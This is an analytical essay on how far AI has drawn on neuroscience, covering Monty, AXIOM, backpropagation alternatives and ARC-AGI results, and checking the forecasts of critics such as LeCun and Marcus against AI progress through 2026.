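Convolutional networks are the clearest case of an idea AI took from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two types of cell. LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. The training also depended on backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change, which didn't come from the study of the visual cortex.

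Temporal-difference learning went mostly the other way. Sutton and Barto started from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to associate events, and by 1988 Sutton had a general algorithm. It learns from the error

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and V is the reward expected from a situation onwards (leaving out the usual discount for delay). Suppose a light always comes on before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. Once V has risen to 1 for the light, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the light itself now causes an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that shifted their response from the juice to the light in just this way. In the mid-1990s Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the match. The algorithm therefore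 explained the brain data, not the reverse.

It is less clear whether experience replay came from neuroscience. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system stored its recent play and trained on random samples of it, which mixed old and new experience. In Asterisk, Marblestone calls the system partly "a digital echo of hippocampal replay", and DeepMind's 2015 paper described the method as biologically inspired. But Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 to get more learning out of each experience, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings of sleeping rats. Neuroscientists had already speculated about something similar, so the two fields probably arrived at the idea separately.

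The origin of attention is disputed. Zador and colleagues trace it to neuroscience, and some earlier image models copied the way eyes move from point to point. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the form that led to transformers in 2014. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later published, Bahdanau described an idea that came from how people translate, not from a finding about neurons. He was trying to let a translation network search the source sentence, and was partly inspired by translation exercises at school. Bengio suggested the name "attention" near the end.

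Transformers complicate any argument from this history. Marblestone concedes that the design "owes little to the brain". Its inventors removed recurrence, which is found throughout the cortex. James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer closely resembles a model of the hippocampus and develops units like place and grid cells, but only after transformers had succeeded. If engineers can arrive at the brain's solutions without studying the brain, the case for copying it is weaker.

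### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later the research company Numenta, takes the idea of cortical uniformity further than most neuroscientists do. The cortex contains many similar columns, each a small patch spanning its full thickness. Hawkins proposes that every column learns complete models of objects, instead of contributing one feature to a single model at the top of a hierarchy. In his theory, each column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object, so a mug's handle keeps the same coordinates however the mug is turned. Columns that sense different parts of the mug then combine their evidence to identify it, a process Hawkins calls voting.

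The theory depends on cells like grid cells representing these coordinates throughout the cortex. Researchers have reported such cells in a few cortical areas, but not in every column, so this part remains a hypothesis.

The Thousand Brains Project began at Numenta and is now an independent non-profit with some funding from the Gates Foundation. Its system, Monty, replaces each column with a "learning module". Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements of how well it works. Monty learns an object as follows:

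1. A simulated camera looks at a small patch of the object. Ordinary code, which involves no learning, reduces the patch to a location, the direction of the surface, its curvature and its colour.
2. The learning module stores these features at a point in the object's reference frame. During training, the researchers tell it which object it is looking at and how the object is turned.
3. The camera moves, and the module adds the movement to its last position to work out where it is now. It stores the new features there.

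To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large set of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, its orientation and the camera's position on it.

1. The first patch might be the side of a mug or of a soup can, at many possible angles. Monty sets up a hypothesis for each possibility that fits.
2. The camera moves, say, 5 centimetres to the right. If the mug is upright, the camera has gone around its side, but if the mug is lying down, the camera may have gone from the base towards the rim. Each hypothesis therefore predicts a different surface.
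3. A hypothesis gains evidence if its prediction fits. It loses evidence if the shape is wrong, whereas a wrong colour only fails to add any.
4. Monty can compare its two leading hypotheses and jump to the spot where they differ most, such as the place where a mug would have a handle.
5. It stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead, or gives its best guess after a maximum number of steps.

When Monty uses several modules, each one also sends the others predictions of what they should be sensing if its own guess is right. For example, if one finger is on the rim of a mug, a finger 8 centimetres below it can't also be on the rim. Adding modules reduced the number of steps Monty needed but left its accuracy about the same.

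### How does Monty compare with deep networks?

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator, one at a time. It had learned each from 14 angles.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With noise in the sensed features | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
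| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

They then compared Monty with vision transformers, which process images. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of the objects from new angles, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images recognised objects about as well as Monty, but was worse at judging their orientation. Training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training the pretrained transformer, mostly because Monty needed no pretraining.

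The systems differed most when they learned the 77 objects one after another. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as it learned more objects, while the vision transformer forgot the earlier ones.

These are real advantages in data and computation, but the comparison favours Monty. Its designers had already written the code that extracts surface shape, and they gave Monty exact coordinates for every patch. The vision transformer had to learn about three-dimensional shape from still pictures with a depth channel. The researchers also didn't train the transformer on altered copies of the images, a standard technique when data is limited, because they wanted both systems to learn from the same material.

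Monty's resistance to forgetting is also less surprising than it sounds, because it stores each object in a separate model. Learning about a banana doesn't change the points that describe a mug. A frozen image network that stored examples of each object and looked for the closest match would be protected in the same way, and would have been a fairer comparison than a network whose weights all change. Robotics researchers have used similar ways of matching shapes and tracking hypotheses for years, as Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge. The tests therefore support using reference frames to learn shapes quickly, but they don't show that Monty can do something conventional engineering can't.

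### What has Monty done since?

Monty did much worse on photographs than on simulated objects. In results from mid-2025, the Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* page reported that Monty identified 73% of ordinary pictures taken with a tablet's depth camera, choosing among 12 objects. It scored 35% in poor light and 40% when a hand covered part of the object. When the researchers swapped one object for another without resetting the system, it identified the new one only 6% to 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten objects. Monty now generates new hypotheses when its best one stops gaining evidence, a change meant to fix this.

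Monty's main published score has moved little. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, cites 98.3% on the 77 objects as of October 2026. The project has built a first dataset of combined objects, such as mugs with logos. Its *Object Behaviors* describes how the theory could cover things that change, such as a stapler that opens and closes, but Goria knew of no implementation a year after the proposal. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticizes Monty for discarding the order of its sensory inputs, though the theory treats that order as fundamental.

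Goria, who works outside the project, extended Monty to distinguish objects that look identical but have a weight hidden in different places. After watching three simulated throws, the extended system identified the right box out of four 79% of the time, while ordinary Monty could only guess. But Goria supplied the laws of motion instead of having the system learn them. A separate physics program that consulted Monty after every throw did at least as well (84%), so the result doesn't depend on putting everything inside one brain-like module.

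These results are far from general intelligence. Monty recognises particular objects that it has already seen, and the tests so far don't require it to use them for anything. The computation it needs per step also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, so 10,000 objects would take about 130 times as much as 77, unless it learned to share parts between models.

### AXIOM and active inference

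Active inference is a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain perception and action by a single principle: an animal acts to keep its surprise low over time. It can do this by improving its model of the world, or by acting to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In AI, this gives a rule for choosing plans:

value of a plan = expected reward + expected information gain

(Researchers usually negate this value, call the result expected free energy and minimise it.) Suppose one plan is worth 1 in reward and would provide no new information, while another is worth 0.6 in reward and 0.5 in information. The agent chooses the second, which totals 1.1. Once it has learned that information, the second plan is worth only 0.6, so the agent chooses the first. The agent therefore explores less as it learns, without a programmed schedule.

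In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to ten simple video games. The AXIOM system uses no neural networks or backpropagation. It divides the screen into objects, sorts them into types, and describes their movement with a small set of patterns such as falling or bouncing. Another part learns what happens when objects meet. When no existing component explains a new event, AXIOM adds one, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job. For instance, if a ball hits the floor in several places and the player loses points each time, AXIOM can generalize that the player will lose points wherever the ball hits the floor.

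The researchers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps to learn each game and compared it with DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer, and with BBF, a data-efficient agent that has no world model. The table shows average total reward, so higher is better.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
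| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 | −96 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. Heins and colleagues' figures show it behind both rivals in *Cross* and *Drive*, although they write that it did at least as well as both in every game. A version with one setting adjusted for each game beat both rivals in all ten. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and updated its model about 12 times as fast.

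Removing the information gain, which active inference's full rule requires, raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though many of these differences were small. But removing the merging step cut the score in *Gold* from 190 to 45 and in *Hunt* from 206 to 48. Most of AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come from its built-in assumptions about objects and its way of generalising from a few events. That makes it similar to EMPA, the game-playing agent with human-like priors, except that AXIOM has to find the objects on the screen itself.

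The games also suit those assumptions, because AXIOM's developer, VERSES, designed them with single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact. VERSES sells software based on active inference, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Dreamer and BBF make fewer assumptions and kept improving with more practice. Heins and colleagues say people had to engineer AXIOM's priors, and they leave harder settings such as Atari and Minecraft to future work.

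### Can networks learn without backpropagation?

Other researchers keep the neural network but replace the way it learns. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find each weight's share of the blame:

error of a unit = slope × Σ (weight to a later unit × error of that later unit)

The slope measures how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. The brain would have trouble sending errors backward, because signals cross a synapse in one direction, and a separate pathway for errors would somehow need access to the strengths of the forward connections. Biologically plausible learning rules use only information available at each connection.

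Predictive coding is one such rule. To train a network with it, researchers hold the input and the correct output fixed and let the activity in between settle before changing the connections. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that, under certain conditions, the resulting changes approximate those of backpropagation.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Bengio introduced the same year, lets the network settle twice. The second time, it nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer:

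change in weight ∝ (aᵢaⱼ with the nudge − aᵢaⱼ without it) / β

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities at the two ends of a connection, and β is the strength of the nudge. If the product of aᵢ and aⱼ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 when β is 0.1, the connection strengthens in proportion to 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. As the nudge gets very small, the rule gives the same changes as gradient descent. The original rule still requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions.

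The learning rules equilibrium propagation and predictive coding match backpropagation only at a modest scale. In 2022 Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke matched it with equilibrium propagation on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues matched it with predictive coding on smaller sets of images, using networks of about five to seven layers, but accuracy fell when they added more layers. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with over 100 layers, though on simple image tasks.

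In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on full-sized ImageNet with a network of about 25 million parameters, but they solved only the problem of the backward connections and still sent errors back layer by layer. Even that network had about 200,000 times fewer parameters than Patel estimates frontier models have. No company is known to have trained a frontier model with any of these rules.

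Matching backpropagation wouldn't give a network a new ability. It might save energy on chips that settle physically, but on ordinary chips the repeated settling slows training. A more interesting claim is that such rules learn better than backpropagation. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues reported that letting activity settle before changing the weights reduced interference between old and new learning, and helped networks learn from fewer examples. If that held for large models, it could improve continual learning and sample efficiency, but they showed it only on small tasks.

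### Too little money, or the wrong designs?

Supporters of brain-based AI can argue that these systems have never had a fair chance. A small non-profit develops Monty, while the companies behind frontier models spend billions of dollars on computing. Today's chips and software also suit the large, dense matrix multiplications that transformers rely on. Convolutional networks looked like a niche technique for over two decades, and an observer in 2005 could easily have concluded that they didn't scale. In 2012, larger datasets and graphics chips enabled one to win the ImageNet competition.

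But lack of money can't explain everything. In 2017, before the huge budgets, the first large transformer trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat every earlier system on a standard English–German translation test. A brain-based design wouldn't need a frontier budget to win a similar contest today, but Monty's and AXIOM's best results are on tests that their own developers chose or designed. Hawkins has also been working on this approach since he founded Numenta in 2005. Some learning rules have also fallen behind as tasks grew. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried several alternatives to backpropagation in 2018, the ones that coped with handwritten digits did far worse on ImageNet.

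So far, the pessimistic reading is better supported for the learning rules, because researchers have struggled to scale them. It is too early to say the same of Monty and AXIOM, which nobody seems to have tested at much larger scale. The bitter lesson counts against their hand-built assumptions, but less against general methods such as reference frames and merging.

A fair test would train both kinds of system at several sizes, with equal data and computing power at each size, and compare how fast their errors fall. Suppose a conventional system's error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation relative to the smallest run. A brain-based system starts with an error 20% higher, but its error falls as C^−0.10. It would catch up when C^0.05 = 1.2, at about 38 times the smallest run's computation, and more money would then be a good investment. If its exponent were 0.06,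 it would need about 80 million times the smallest run's computation, and if the exponent were below 0.05, it would never catch up.

The two systems in each comparison would also need equal help. Monty should be compared with a deep network that gets the same coordinates and surface features, can store examples, and has the same number of looks at each object. The researchers could then increase the number of objects from 77 to thousands and put them in cluttered rooms. AXIOM's rival should get the same information about objects as AXIOM, and both should play games that neither team designed. Any pretraining data should count towards the total. The effort spent on tuning should count too, because a method tuned by thousands of engineers can look better than an equally good one tuned by ten.

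## How have the critics' predictions fared as AI improved?

Nobody has yet run a fair comparison of brain-based and conventional systems, but some of the critics' predictions about what conventional systems would never do are specific and old enough to check.

### LeCun on tables, cars and cats

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if you push a table, anyone can tell that an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months after the interview, handled this kind of reasoning with ease.

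GPT-4 was an imperfect test of LeCun's forecast, because it had also trained on images and his example was already on the internet. But the argument behind the forecast was weak anyway. People rarely write that objects move with whatever they rest on, but they do write about waiters carrying trays and cups left on car roofs. A model that learns to predict such stories can learn the rule without seeing it stated.

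In the same interview, LeCun complained that cars couldn't drive themselves properly even after millions of hours of simulated practice. Waymo's cars now can, but they needed far more practice than a teenager does. He also said the best systems didn't have "as much common sense as a house cat", but nobody can check this without an agreed way to measure a cat's common sense.

LeCun expected reinforcement learning and continual learning, among other problems, to become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once machines had learned good models of the world. Reinforcement learning instead became a main source of progress in reasoning, but only after pretraining had given models a great deal of knowledge to start from, which is roughly the order he had in mind.

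In April 2026 he said at Brown University that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. That forecast can't be confirmed until 2031, but a system that reached that level before then would refute it.

### Marcus on the wall

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Its main argument was that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever" and that better word prediction wasn't the same as "genuine comprehension" (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*).

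The title was wrong as a forecast. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and OpenAI's loss figures show no wall up to late 2026. The text was more careful. Its phrase "might not hold forever" is true of any trend and therefore hard to refute.

Marcus was more specific in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, an essay he wrote more than three years after the release of GPT-2. He gave examples of easy word problems that the latest models at the time got wrong, and blamed the errors on a lack of world models, which he called "the central flaw in large language models". Frontier models now solve far harder word problems. Either they have learned enough of a world model to solve them or they didn't need one, and both possibilities weaken his diagnosis.

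His most checkable forecast is a bet that he offered Elon Musk in 2022. Marcus listed five things that he thought AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, and said he would lose if it managed three of them:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
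- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The last of these predictions seems closest to being proved wrong. In September 2025 a system from the company Math Inc. translated a proof of the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, with some human guidance. Current models can also process a whole novel, though whether they meet the prediction's standard of "reliably" is debatable. The prediction about cooking still holds, as Zador and colleagues' omelette example shows.

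Supporters of scaling have made bad forecasts too. Marcus quotes the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas, who said in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and only scale remained. He also quotes Musk, who predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

### Do models know what they don't know?

Zador and colleagues partly blame hallucination on models having no record of what they have and haven't experienced. The strongest version of this claim is that models have no signal of what they don't know. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found evidence against that version. The probabilities that large models gave to answers on multiple-choice questions roughly matched how often those answers were right. Models could also learn to predict whether they would know an answer, though less well on unfamiliar kinds of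 question.

In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported large differences in how leading models use this information. For the factual questions that each model failed to answer correctly, the firm measured how often the model had guessed instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, guessed 11% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

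A low rate could mean that a model refuses to answer most questions. Suppose a model can answer half the questions correctly but has no signal of which half. To reach a 4% rate, it would have to refuse about 92% of all questions, and it would answer only about 4% correctly. A leading model is unlikely to be that unhelpful, so Argon probably has a useful signal of which questions it can't answer correctly.

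Training can also teach a model to ignore such a signal. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to tests that reward guessing.

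The strong claim therefore looks wrong, and the differences between models probably have more to do with training than with a missing memory system. But Marcus wrote in 2025 that hallucinations "still plague even the newest systems", and that remains true of models that guess about half the time when they don't know the answer.

### Proofs and long tasks

AI has most clearly exceeded critics' expectations in mathematics. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions OpenAI's proof about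 the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force.

These successes were part of a broader rise in solved math problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On a longer list of 300 problems, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, slightly less than the share among human results over the past decade, so AI has done more than look for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

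The results are hard to reconcile with Yuan Cao's view that a model with fixed weights can't produce truly new ideas. He could reply that people had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely. That is a stronger reply than saying the proofs combine known techniques in new ways, because human mathematicians also do a lot of that, and they had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers see an "invention gap" in tasks that require new ideas, and plan to test for it in 2027.

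AI has also become much better at long tasks, which LeCun had given a mathematical reason to doubt. In a 2023 talk he argued that models that write one token after another are "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one in 10,000 tokens wrong, an answer of 100,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that no mistake can be undone, but a model that reasons in writing can detect a mistake and correct it.

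METR measures progress on long tasks by the "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Length here means how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

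Horizons are also growing faster. METR first estimated that they doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold a year, and METR's November figure was 3.6 months. Under LeCun's formula, the horizon would double only when the error rate halved. Either models now make errors much less often or they recover from them, and LeCun had said the problem couldn't be fixed.

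However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Marcus argued in 2025 that reasoning models would do well at mathematics and code, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data, but were "unlikely to work well" in the open-ended real world. He was right about where the largest gains would come. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks without easily checked answers, though progress there is harder to measure.

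### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher and prominent critic of scaling, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles. He and his colleagues have replaced it twice as AI improved.

| | What the solver has to do | People | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 64% on average | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | OpenAI's o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power (December 2024) |
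| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | About 60% on average | Competition winner: 24.03% (2025) | Competition winner: 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game | 100% | Best model at launch: 0.51% | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning retained |

People's scores vary widely around the averages, and every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means finishing every level in no more moves than the human baseline, which comes from first-time players.

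The early results support the critics. OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining GPT-4.5, but the model scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 in February 2025, two months after o3's success on the same benchmark. Reasoning at length before answering improved scores far more than enlarging the pretrained model did.

ARC-AGI-3 is more awkward for both sides. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. With this help, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, changed the procedure further:

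1. The model decides which parts of the screen are objects and what it needs to keep track of.
2. It writes the game's rules as a computer program.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and revises it when a prediction fails.
4. It plans moves by running the program.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this procedure and 95.35% with it, with no change to the model's weights. For the higher score, however, the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

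Critics had said that language models lack memory and a separate world model for planning. Providing substitutes for both made an enormous difference, so the diagnosis was largely right for these games. But the substitutes were a stored record and a program that the model wrote itself, and neither was modelled on the hippocampus or the cortex. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra also invented its own shorthand for the rules and state of a game. EMPA, the game-playing agent with human-like priors, needed its designers to supply such a language.

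Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that AI doesn't always need more experience than people to learn something new, at least when it can draw on pretraining. But the games are simpler than a kitchen, because the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and the game waits for the player to move.

Smaller systems can do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model that ran offline with limited hardware. On the public leaderboards, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it made short series of moves to test possible rules, then recorded which ones it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in design and training, not to any single component.

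### Which predictions have held up?

The critics were right that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough on their own, since progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up was WeirdML V2, which allows a model just five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the new methods help most with the kinds of task that developers train for, as Marcus expected.

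LeCun exaggerated when he said in April 2026 that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", since robots were already tidying unfamiliar homes, though not reliably. The weaker prediction that physical skills would lag far behind language and mathematics has held up well. Deployed models still don't learn continuously as people do, and training one from scratch still takes vastly more data than a child gets. Marcus's view in February 2025 that general intelligence was unlikely in the near term has also held up so far.

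Some forecasts set no date by which they could be proved wrong. Marcus told investors to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". In a talk quoted by Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said of reaching human-level AI just by scaling up language models, "This is just not going to happen." No frontier developer now relies on scaling alone, so even a system that matched people at everything wouldn't prove him wrong.

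### Did the missing ingredients come from neuroscience?

METR found a sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which suggests that methods are changing within pretraining too. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in resources should bring a gradual slowdown, because each multiplication of resources by a given factor removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss. If that share is 20%, a loss of 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, so each step gains less than the one before.

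Computing power alone is unlikely to explain the sevenfold speed-up. If OpenAI's pretraining resources had been growing fourfold a year, a speed-up that large with unchanged methods would take growth of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000-fold, a year. OpenAI may have limited the size of its earlier models to keep them cheap, which would exaggerate the speed-up. But better methods or better data probably account for much of it. OpenAI hasn't published what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether neuroscience contributed.

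Recent brain research contributed little to the known additions to AI systems. Written reasoning came from experiments with prompts and intermediate steps, while tools, saved notes and condensed records are ordinary software engineering. Reinforcement learning draws on theories of animal learning, but those are decades old.

Even the companies that scale their models the most are looking for new designs. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

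### Does it matter if AI learns inefficiently?

Patel estimates that the gap between models and people is large, but he explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* why companies may not need to care. A company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions, while a person has to recoup the cost of an education over one career.

For common work, a model that learns much less efficiently than a person can still be cheaper to train per task. If training a person for a job costs $50,000 and the person does 60,000 tasks over a career, the training costs about 83 cents a task. A company that spends $500 million training a model for the same job spends 10,000 times as much, but if the model does a billion tasks, its training costs only 50 cents a task.

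Spending $500 million to teach a model a rare task, such as one that only 1,000 people a year need done, would be absurd. The same is true of knowledge that applies to only one company or client, unless the model can pick it up from documents and notes.

Reinforcement learning also needs a model to succeed sometimes, because training can't reinforce a success that never happens. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. If the chance is 1 in a million, that falls to 0.1%. So for work unlike anything in its training, a model may never start learning without human examples. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

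Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. AI research suits current training methods in that experiments often give a clear score. Qiushi Engine, the AI research system that led a BabyLM leaderboard, is already a small example of this approach. But its lead was narrow, and finding a learning algorithm as efficient as a child's may take an idea that no current model is likely to try. Patel leaves open whether inefficient learners can find such an algorithm.

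Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist before founding DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. He didn't say those ideas would come from neuroscience, so by his odds the chance that AGI depends on another big idea from brain research is at most about half, and probably a good deal lower.
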